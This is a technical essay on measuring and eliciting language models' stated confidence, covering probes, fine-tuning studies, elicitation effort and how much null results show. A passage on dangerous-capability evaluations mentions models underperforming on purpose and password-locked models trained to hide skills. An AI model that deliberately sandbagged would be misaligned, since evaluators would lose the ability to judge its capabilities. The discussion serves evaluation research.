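When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activity of the top components with an average, ECE in Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.570 to 0.018 on one dataset, and the Brier score fell by 0.334. If the model had overstated its accuracy by 0.57 on every question, lowering every report by that amount would have cut the Brier score by 0.325. Nearly all the improvement could therefore come from lower confidence overall, rather than from confidence that better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether that separation improved.

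### From "the information is there" to "the failure is in the readout"

Put as an argument, the case for a readout failure runs as follows.

1. A probe separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than stated confidence does.
2. The probe's lead comes from information in the model's activity, not from the wording of the questions or the labels used to train the probe.
3. The computation that writes the confidence number could draw on that information.
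4. Therefore the model is able to state better confidence than it does, and a better protocol would bring it out.

Probes often outperform stated confidence in open-weight models. How much of this advantage remains after accounting for a text-only baseline depends on the model, as Kazei's results for Qwen and Llama show. The weakest step in the argument from probe results is the claim that the model's own computation could use the information. A program can be trained to find cats in a camera's images, but this doesn't make the camera able to report cats. Similarly, a successful probe shows what the model and the probe can do together. The layers that produce the stated confidence may be unable to pick out the direction that the probe learned from a thousand labelled answers.

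Steering along the correctness direction would test this. If the stated number changed, that would show that the model's computation is at least sensitive to that direction. Miao and Ungar instead steered along the direction for stated confidence, which was the one most likely to change the number.

Two findings together give the best reply to the objection. First, stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B already depends on an evaluation stored after the answer, so a route from self-assessment to report exists. Second, training can make much better use of it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model for stating high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 0.345 to 0.358, but its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating a confidence of 0.358 would have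 given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model's stated confidence after training does separate right answers from wrong ones, which is information it could learn to report but didn't report by default.

Guo and colleagues found that the model's internal representations stayed largely the same after training, and they conclude that training sharpened a structure that was already there. This supports the readout account, but it can't rule out that training built a link that was missing, because we would expect a small change near the output in either case.

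## Elicitation effort, from a better prompt to training

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which takes far more effort than rewording a prompt. A model that scores at chance after one prompt may only need a better prompt. If it still scores at chance after a serious attempt at training, we have more reason to doubt that it has the ability. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much elicitation effort went into a result.

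Effort is whatever the tester spends: prompts tried, examples written, tokens of reasoning, answers sampled, labelled training questions, and staff time. These don't add up to one number, but the methods can be put in order by how far they change the model:

| Method | Main cost | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better decoding or parsing | Analysis, sometimes token probabilities | Nothing in the model or its input |
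| Rewording the request | Staff time, trial questions | The input |
| Examples in the prompt | Questions with known answers | The input, which now hints at where the model fails |
| Reasoning before the report | Tokens | The text the model can draw on |
| Several samples, combined | One more answer per sample | Nothing in the model; a program outside it does the combining |
| A trained probe | Labelled answers, access to internal activity | A reader outside the model |
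| Fine-tuning | Labelled answers, computing time, access to training | The model's parameters |

Training a model can take less time than sampling from it repeatedly. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence better, in four minutes on four graphics processors. Evaluating a fine-tuned model took another minute, while averaging the confidence over three sampled replies from a model without the fine-tuning took ten minutes.

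### Score against effort

Scores at several levels of elicitation effort are more informative than a single score. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured part of this range for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 270 open-ended questions, about half on facts and half on mathematics. They controlled the amount of reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens, and if the model stopped early, they added "Wait" and let it continue. The model then gave an answer and its confidence in that answer.

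| Questions | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, 200 tokens | AUROC, no reasoning | AUROC, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Facts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

AUROC over all questions was 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.85 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning. A tester who allowed no reasoning might have concluded that this model can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC rose by 0.16 over the first 200 tokens and by another 0.13 over the next 3,200, so each additional token helped less on average.

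If the score is still rising at the highest effort tested, the test stopped too early. A score that levels off is better evidence of a limit, but only for the kind of effort that was varied. For example, the failure of twenty different prompts is little evidence of what reasoning or training would do.

A curve can also rise through luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness, using 262 right and 262 wrong answers, so that each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score 0.547 on average. The tester has to run the winning prompt again on new questions before trusting its score.

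### Does reasoning reveal confidence or create it?

In Podolak and Verma's experiment, average confidence in right answers stayed near 95 percent as the reasoning got longer, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80 percent. Accuracy on the fact questions barely changed, so the longer reasoning there mostly made confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

They then gave the reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one the first model would choose. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini spread its probability over the candidates, the higher the uncertainty score. With the longest reasoning, this score separated right from wrong answers about as well as the first model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model cannot access its own uncertainty directly and has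 to write out the alternatives first, much as a tester learns about uncertainty by sampling several answers.

The reader's performance shows that the text contains a useful confidence signal, but it is weaker evidence that the stated number comes from the text. Two scores can have the same AUROC and still disagree about individual answers. The rank correlation between these two was only 0.57, so they share about a third of their variation. The prompt had also told the model to reason about its confidence, and the printed example includes the remark "My confidence is high", which a reader could detect without weighing any alternatives.

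The result also does not rule out a signal that exists before any reasoning. The AUROC of 0.66 on fact questions without reasoning is low but above chance, and Kumaran and colleagues traced confidence ratings in Gemma 3 27B to a stored evaluation even though that model wrote no reasoning. The no-reasoning condition is also unusual for a model trained to reason, because it removes a stage the model normally depends on.

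In the same study, sampling ten short answers without reasoning and grouping them by meaning gave an AUROC of 0.88 for the most frequent answer. So the model's distribution over answers already contained a good deal of evidence about its errors before it reasoned, but a confidence number written straight after one answer made little use of it. Reasoning probably brings some of that evidence into the text, where the model can use it. On mathematics, reasoning must also create new evidence, because a completed calculation can expose a mistake that no earlier step contained.

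Better confidence estimates after 3,000 tokens of checking can still support a claim about the model's capacity, since giving it room to reason is a feasible protocol, but they are not evidence that the model "knew" before it reasoned.

### Training Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli used methods listed at the bottom of the table. Under a minimal prompt, Gemma 3 4B reported confidence at the ceiling for 97.7 percent of 1,000 trivia questions, and its reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The model contained more information than those reports showed. A probe trained on 2,000 other trivia questions had an AUROC between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token it read, and the spread of the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply had an AUROC of 0.701.

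Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of those 2,000 questions and counted how many were right. The count set the confidence the model was trained to state, from 5 percent for no right answers to 95 percent for ten. Each training example contained a question, the model's most frequent answer and the target confidence. The training method, LoRA, adjusts a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

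The preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95, and a model can fit such data by writing 95 every time. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. These results met the preregistered criterion for stopping.

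Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions, clearly labelling this run as exploratory:

| Trivia questions | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Confidence at the ceiling | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions, and it scored 0.501. Practice at writing confidence numbers was therefore not enough without targets that matched the questions.

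The retrained model almost always gave one of two confidence values. It wrote 95 for 498 questions, where 77.1 percent of its answers were right, and 5 for 494 questions, where 22.3 percent were right. These values are useful for detecting errors but are not calibrated, since both are off by more than 17 percentage points. The paper reports a paired gain in AUROC of 0.168, with an interval from 0.132 to 0.203, although the two published scores differ by 0.220. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the gain is large by either figure.

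The lost accuracy makes the result harder to interpret. The cause is probably something the two runs share rather than training on wrong answers, because the filtered run contained no wrong answers and lost just as much accuracy. The model now gives different answers, and its confidence refers to those. Its AUROC could therefore have risen because the new answers are easier to classify, without the model getting any better at judging the old ones. Cacioli argues that the shuffled control is evidence against this, but the results don't include the shuffled-control model's accuracy on trivia, so readers can't check whether it lost as much.

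### The target that needed an answer key

Cacioli calls the number of correct samples self-consistency and writes that the targets come from the model's own sampling distribution, "not from an external correctness oracle". The quoted part is wrong because, although the model produces the samples, counting the correct ones requires an answer key.

Consistency usually means agreement among a model's samples, which can be measured without an answer key. Counting the right samples requires a key and can give a very different result. If a model always answers half the questions correctly and always repeats one wrong answer to each of the others, agreement is the same for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5. The count of right samples has an AUROC of 1.

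This explains the benchmark of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for ten-sample self-consistency. On 84.6 percent of the 2,000 training questions, the model got either all ten samples right or none. If the held-out questions are similar, knowing how many samples were right is almost the same as knowing whether one more answer will be right. Counting the correct samples requires the answer key, so no user of the model could compute the benchmark. The claim that the retrained model recovers 77.5 percent of this signal therefore doesn't mean much. The percentage is also too high because it measures AUROC from zero, when chance level is 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the model recovers 0.274 out of 0.499, or 55 percent.

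The study shows that a small model can learn from 2,000 questions with correctness labels to state a number that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It doesn't show that the model learned to report its own consistency.

### Tests for revealing and installing

Training can reveal an ability a model already had or create a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviour more likely from extending the set of behaviours a model can reach. The type of training doesn't determine which occurred, because fine-tuning on good examples can add new behaviour and reinforcement learning can merely amplify old behaviour. Several tests help distinguish the two, though each has limitations.

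One is how little data the training needs. A model that already has the ability should need only a few examples to show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a quantity measured in bits. The cost of a label is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives it, so a label that surprises the model costs more. They add up the cost of $n$ training labels, each measured just before the model trains on it, and subtract what $n$ new labels would cost the finished model:

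$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one label in bits, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before it trains on example $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on a new label under the final model $\theta^*$. Suppose the loss on each "right" or "wrong" label is 1 bit at first and 0.75 bits after training. The model has absorbed about 12 bits if the loss drops after 50 examples, and about 250 bits if it declines steadily over 2,000. With random labels, the loss stays at 1 bit, so the result is zero.

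Learning the reply format can confound the measurement. If the model initially gives the required format a probability of one in a thousand, the first label takes about 10 extra bits to encode, and those bits are unrelated to the ability. Needing little data also doesn't prove that the model had a hidden ability, because one example can sometimes settle which of many rules applies, as Donoway and colleagues show with a toy model.

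Comparing a model trained on the real targets with a control trained on shuffled targets rules out gains from format and from training in general. The comparison can't show whether training revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, since a model that learned something new from the real targets would also beat the control.

Improvement on new subjects is stronger evidence that the model has learned to report some general internal signal. If it has only learned which trivia topics it fails on, that won't help it in medicine. Training should also leave the answers unchanged, or the tester should at least score the trained model's confidence on the original answers.

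The same tests apply to two other studies. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take several facts to answer. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option.

| Test | Cacioli, no filter | Li and colleagues | Yax and colleagues |
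|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training questions | 2,000 | 2,000 | About 10,000 to 109,000 |
| Shuffled targets | No gain | Not reported | Not reported |
| New subjects | AUROC on MMLU up from 0.535 to 0.616 | Mean AUROC on four new datasets up by 0.08 to 0.13 | One signal transfers, another doesn't |
| Original answers | Accuracy down 7.5 points | Accuracy changes between −5.7 and +5.4 points | Kept, because a separate copy makes the prediction |

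Cacioli's evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2 to 77.4 percent, a surprising effect of training on trivia, and the format of the replies changed as well. The model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 56.1 percent, which Cacioli takes as confirmation that the real targets caused the gain. But the parser could read only 66 of that model's 498 replies, and 56.1 percent corresponds to 37 right answers out of those 66, so its accuracy on the other 432 is unknown. Missing replies can't explain the gain in the model trained on real targets, because its accuracy would be 73 percent even if all 28 of its unreadable replies were wrong. The gain might instead come from a change in how that model answers multiple-choice questions.

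### What ConfTuner adds

Li and colleagues trained on plain labels of right and wrong, with no sampling. Their loss takes the squared error of every confidence $c$ that the model could state, on a 0–1 scale, and weights it by the probability $q(c)$ that the model gives to that number. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{c} q(c)\,(c - z)^2$$

This is the expected Brier score of a sampled confidence number. It is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to the true chance that its answer is right, so greedy decoding and expected-value decoding would give the same result after perfect training.

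For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the average AUROC of the model's reported confidence over five datasets from 0.592 to 0.674 and lowered ECE from 0.277 to 0.108. Two comparisons suggest that much of the discrimination was available before training. P(True) already had an AUROC of 0.669 in the untrained model but a poor ECE of 0.343, so compared with this signal, training mainly improved calibration. Training only a new output layer on the frozen model gave an AUROC of 0.656, about four-fifths of the gain from 0.592 to 0.674.

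Other results suggest that the model is using a skill other than self-knowledge. When the trained Llama model rated answers written by GPT-4o, its average AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have been judging the questions and answers themselves. It may do the same, at least in part, with its own answers.

The choice of training data also matters. When the same model was trained on mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA, its AUROC went from 0.602 to 0.598 on TriviaQA and from 0.688 to 0.655 on HotpotQA, yet its ECE roughly halved on both. Training on mathematics lowered the model's confidence on factual questions but didn't make it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

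### Consistency travels, accuracy stays at home

Yax and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed transfer. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of training. The 0.04 is a low-effort baseline for stated confidence, because the untrained models had to write a percentage within five tokens, and even the chat models received the request as raw text without their usual conversation format. After training, the researchers read the estimate from a probe instead of the model's words, so the 0.73 doesn't measure stated confidence.

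The interesting part is what the trained estimate follows. For each question the researchers computed how concentrated the original model's probabilities $p_j$ were over the $M$ options:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

They call this output consistency. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88. An estimate will be high on this question if it tracks consistency and low if it tracks accuracy.

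On medical topics absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training set contained harder multiplication and easy addition, so the test questions were similar to the training questions. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine or science, the estimates again tracked consistency.

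The order of learning fits this account. In science and medicine, the models picked up consistency early in training and only later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions. That later knowledge didn't help with new topics. By the tests above, training seems to have revealed the consistency signal but installed the knowledge of accuracy, which resembles a memorized track record. However, anyone who can read the option probabilities can compute consistency without training, and consistency can't expose a mistake that the model makes with full confidence.

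Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models chiefly for stating a confidence that matched the agreement among their own sampled answers, with smaller rewards for being correct. Training on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset improved this match across ten varied tasks, from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect. Training on mathematics or on questions about answerability instead gave 0.81. Mathematics training transferred much better here than it did for Li and colleagues, as one would expect if consistency is the more general signal. Here too, training changed the answers. It can also change how consistent a model is, so some of the improvement may come from the agreement among samples moving towards the stated confidence.

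Generalization depended on the training method as well as the data. With a standard version of the same reinforcement learning, which gave the model no bonus for predicting its own performance, Qwen3-8B improved on the training task from 0.53 to 0.75, but its ten-task average fell slightly, to 0.51. An evaluator who had tried only that version could have concluded that the ability doesn't generalize.

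### Effort in tests of other abilities

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities have the same problem with higher stakes, because an attacker who tries harder may find a skill that they missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as using prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model tools like a command line, choosing the best of several replies, and having several copies of a model criticize each other. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case a better prompt may not be enough.

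The institute's checklist includes a baseline, a pilot study and protection against leaks between training and test questions. Its researchers also report failed attempts, which makes it possible to plot score against effort. The institute also relates effort to the people who might misuse a model, because they differ in skill and computing power. For this purpose, the main question is whether an attacker has the resources to fine-tune the model, and it matters little whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or installs it.

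In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor elicitation can understate an ability and that tuning a protocol too closely to the test can also distort the result. It recommends the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This is sensible for stated confidence if testers put comparable effort into each model. If they tried twenty prompts on one model and only one on another, the results would reflect their effort as much as the models' abilities.

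NAAIMES also asks evaluators who adjust a protocol to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For a test of stated confidence, they might record that they tried seven prompts on 200 practice questions, used greedy decoding and ten samples, allowed up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, did no training, spent two days on the work, and scored the best prompt once on 1,000 new questions. Another team can use this record to continue from where the first one stopped.

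## What a null result does and does not show

Good records matter most when a test result is null. Failing a test doesn't prove that a capacity is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's mistaken beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Passing doesn't prove that the capacity is present either, since a student can pass by cheating. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), AI researchers apply this caution mostly to successes, looking for tricks behind good scores but tending to accept bad ones.

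Getting from "no sign under this protocol" to "no capacity" takes four premises:

1. The evaluator read and scored the replies correctly.
2. The scores show no sign of the capacity.
3. If the model had the capacity, this protocol would very probably have shown it.
4. Nothing else known about the model makes the capacity likely.

An evaluator can check for scoring errors by reading the raw replies, which would include any answers the parser missed. The weak point in concluding that a model lacks an ability is usually the assumption that the test would have detected it, because a null result doesn't show how often the same test misses an ability that is present.

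### How much a null result changes the odds

Detection power is the probability $d$ that a test finds a capacity the model has. The false-positive rate $f$ is the probability that it finds one the model lacks. If $p$ is the probability of the capacity before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a null:

$$P(\text{capacity} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With even prior odds and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a test that detects the capacity 30 percent of the time leaves a probability of 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or 42 percent. The evaluator has learned very little. The table compares this with a much better test:

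| Result | Test detects the capacity 30% of the time | Test detects it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One null | 42% | 5% |
| Five independent nulls | 18% | Under 0.001% |
| Five nulls that share one flaw | 42% | 5% |
| One null, prior probability 80% | 75% | 17% |

The five flawed tests add nothing to the first because the same flaw hid the capacity each time. This could happen with five rewordings of a request for a number, all answered using greedy decoding. The bottom row might apply when a probe has already found relevant information inside the model.

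Even a suspected flaw in the protocols limits how much repeated null results can show. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that every protocol an evaluator has tried would completely hide the capacity. With even prior odds that the model has the capacity, and ignoring false positives, no number of null results from these protocols can lower that probability below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 percent. A different kind of test would be more informative than a hundred more runs of the same ones.

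### Estimating detection power

A test can miss an ability because the protocol fails to elicit it or because there are too few replies to show it. Detection power is the probability that the protocol elicits the ability multiplied by the probability that the replies are then enough to show it.

In the earlier example of 262 right and 262 wrong answers, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate detects a signal only if the measured AUROC is above 0.541. A model with a true AUROC of 0.60 would exceed that threshold about 99 percent of the time, one with 0.55 about 64 percent, and one with 0.53 about 33 percent. More questions would make the weaker signals easier to detect. But if the prompt brings out the signal in only three models out of ten, detection power can't exceed 30 percent, however many questions the evaluator asks.

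An evaluator can estimate how often a test detects an ability by running it on a positive control, a model that certainly has the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models for safety tests but almost never report how often the test succeeds on them. Kaur adds that the success rate on models without the property also matters. If a method of attack succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If it instead succeeds on 85 percent of the safe ones, a failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds.

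In tests of stated confidence, Cacioli's retrained Gemma 3 4B, with an AUROC of 0.774, could serve as a positive control for the parser, the answer key and the metric. It would be a poor control for the prompt, because training taught the model how to respond to requests to state its confidence.

Another kind of control is a model with a deliberately hidden skill. Developers train the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then check whether elicitation without the password recovers the skill, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out two limits. A skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one hidden by accident. And developers can hide only skills they already know how to bring out, so these controls don't test whether elicitation would recover abilities no one has yet seen.

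The remaining check is to vary the protocol, though only comparisons within one study isolate its effect. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. But the two ranges come from different studies, with different models and questions, so the protocol is only one possible cause of the difference.

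### Twenty models and a yes-or-no question

A large null result shows how hard these judgements can be. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether 20 models, from the older Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could judge their own chance of success on a particular question, without attempting it, better than a general sense of difficulty would allow.

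The experiments used six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 items each, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics and scientific programming. The main prompt showed the question and asked whether the model could answer it correctly without extra help, such as a background passage or the list of options. The model wrote a brief explanation and then "true" or "false", at temperature zero. For most benchmarks, a second prompt told the model that it had succeeded with the help and asked whether it could have done so without it.

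The main analysis compares models in pairs. If model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, does A in fact do better? Moran and Whiting measure this with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, but the logic is easier to see with covariances. Let $P$ be a model's result on each question and $C$ its confidence:

$$\mathrm{cov}(P_A - P_B,\; C_A - C_B) = \bigl[\mathrm{cov}(P_A, C_A) + \mathrm{cov}(P_B, C_B)\bigr] - \bigl[\mathrm{cov}(P_A, C_B) + \mathrm{cov}(P_B, C_A)\bigr]$$

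The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, and the second measures how well it tracks the other model's results. If A's confidence predicts B's results as well as it predicts A's own, the brackets cancel, however good those predictions are.

They nearly did cancel, with an average τ of 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even this small effect disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. A weak model with low confidence and a strong one with high confidence will produce a positive τ even if neither model's confidence carries any information about individual questions.

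The exception was the easier mathematics set, where τ averaged 0.072 and the signal persisted when only models of similar accuracy were compared. It came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason. Many reasoning models had solved the problem in their explanation before answering that they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this because they are looking for self-assessment without an attempt. That suits their question, but a user who only wants a reliable number wouldn't mind the model trying the problem first.

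Moran and Whiting give three reasons for using such a plain protocol. First, not every provider supplies token probabilities, and once a model has written its reasoning, the probabilities of its final verdict mostly reflect that text. Second, models from different companies use numerical scales differently, which would complicate comparisons. Third, Moran and Whiting expect simple effects of wording to cancel when two models receive the same prompt.

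These are good reasons for a study that compares models, but the last covers only some effects of wording. Comparing models removes overconfidence that a prompt adds equally to all of them, but it can't reveal a difference if the prompt keeps every model from using the information it has about itself. A weakness of the yes-or-no question would affect all 20 models on all six benchmarks, so they don't amount to 120 independent tests.

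### Information the verdict left out

Moran and Whiting also looked for information in the explanations. For each benchmark they picked a typical model (two for general knowledge), asked it for a verdict on each question 20 times at temperature 1, and used the share of positive verdicts as its confidence. They compared this with a simple classifier that counted features of the text, such as hedging words, self-corrections and length. They had trained the classifier on which answers were right. The AUROC values were:

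| Benchmark and model | Model's own verdicts | Average verdict of all models | Classifier, question text | Classifier, question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Academic subjects, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
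| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The classifier that read the explanation beat the model's own verdicts on three of the six benchmarks, and on the general-knowledge set the result differed between the two models. Some of the classifier's success on legal contracts came from the question alone, but the explanation added 0.126 there and about 0.07 on the other two. The explanations contained useful evidence about the models' chances of success that was not reflected in their verdicts.

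This weakens the premise that the protocol would have revealed any ability the model had, since at least some predictive information was missing from the verdict. It doesn't overturn the null result, because the extra evidence may concern how hard the question is for any model.

The average verdict of all the models beat the typical model's own verdict in six of seven rows. This is weaker evidence against private self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging 20 different models also removes errors that 20 samples from one model would share. A more direct test would check whether a model's own verdict improves a prediction that already uses the average.

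### How far the null reaches

The study's statistical analysis is sound. To check it, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each verdict with its own result. This simulates models whose confidence is as accurate as before but shares nothing with that of other models. The shuffled data gave a clearly higher τ than the real data, except on the easier mathematics set. The analysis can therefore detect private self-knowledge of that strength if the verdicts contain it.

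A yes-or-no test can't detect differences in confidence that don't change the answer. A model that gives itself a 90 percent chance of being right on one question and 60 percent on another will say yes to both. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that a verdict at temperature zero may hide a marginal preference.

Other protocols could make up for this weakness, but their results are mixed. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) put in more effort by fine-tuning models on about 10,000 examples of right and wrong answers. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict its own success from the question alone, was right 77.6 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5 72B was right 78.2 percent of the time when predicting Llama's success. They conclude that models have little privileged information about themselves. But Llama answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly, so predicting success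 every time would have scored about as well as either model. Since neither model beat that baseline, comparing them has little power to reveal an advantage for one of them. The paper's similar findings in other settings are stronger evidence.

Testing on a subset of the questions partly reversed another null result. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But on about 80 percent of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so a good prediction for one was also good for the other. On the factual questions where they differed, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5 percent, though it gave none in mathematics. The main tests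 used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because the probes used internal activity, the result doesn't show that the models could state this information themselves.

Studies of how well models predict their own behaviour conflict too. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of how they would act correlated at only 0.24 with what they did, even after they had seen the exact test items. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer.

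Moran and Whiting's null result is therefore strong evidence about the use closest to their test. If a system asks several models whether they can handle a question and sends it to one that answers yes, those replies are unlikely to show which model has the advantage. Moran and Whiting go further in their introduction and conclude that models "have little understanding of their specific capabilities". That may be true, but they didn't test numerical confidence, confidence in an answer the model has just written, or models trained to report confidence. The verdicts may still be useful, because a signal shared by all models can help find errors. GPT-4o's verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.731 on general knowledge.

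### The case against always trying harder

Researchers can respond to any null result by saying that a better prompt would have worked. If that response were always accepted, nothing could count as evidence that an ability is absent. People who believe a model has a hidden ability should share the burden of proof, which they can do by stating beforehand how much effort ought to reveal it, for example 50 prompts, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 labelled training questions. If that effort fails, they should become less confident that the ability exists, even though there will always be some prompt that nobody has tried.

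Searching for a prompt also produces false successes, as with the 20 useless prompts in the previous section. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Even if the search always succeeded when the model had the ability, a success would raise the probability that the model has it from 50 percent to only 61 percent (1 / 1.64). Retesting the winning prompt once on new questions lowers the false-success rate from 64 to 3.2 percent. If this second test detects a real ability 95 percent of the time, passing it raises the probability to 97 percent.

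Testing on new questions from the same benchmark doesn't catch every false success, though. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that apparent gains in self-knowledge can come from the prompt template or from shortcuts that suit one benchmark. A model told to doubt long questions might pass again on any set where long questions are harder. The evaluator needs a different kind of question to detect such a shortcut.

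A practical objection to searching for a better protocol is that most people who ask a chat assistant how sure it is will use a simple request and read whatever number comes back. Their results depend on the model's default behaviour, and a null result about that behaviour needs no assumption about hidden abilities, because the test matches how they use the model. The near-constant confidence of the seven small models is a defect for anyone who uses a similar prompt, whatever a better protocol might recover.

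### What a missed ability costs

How much evidence a null result must provide depends on the consequences of being wrong. According to Kaur, if wrongly assuming an ability is absent is $L$ times as bad as wrongly assuming it is present, an evaluator should act as if it is absent only when the odds that it is present are at most $1/L$.

In a test of stated confidence, a false null and a false success are often about equally harmful. After a false null, a company might ignore a usable number and pay for repeated sampling, or send more questions to people than it needs to. After a false success, it would rely on numbers that don't catch errors, which could easily be worse. If the two are equally harmful, even the weak test's 42 percent is low enough to act as though the ability is absent.

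In safety tests, the two errors usually differ more in how much harm they do. After a false null, a developer might release a model that can help with a serious attack, whereas a false alarm might mean an unnecessary delay. If a false null is 100 times as harmful, the odds that the model has the ability must fall to 1 to 100 before the developer treats it as absent. Starting from even odds, this takes two independent nulls from a test that detects the ability 95 percent of the time, but 16 from one that detects it 30 percent of the time.

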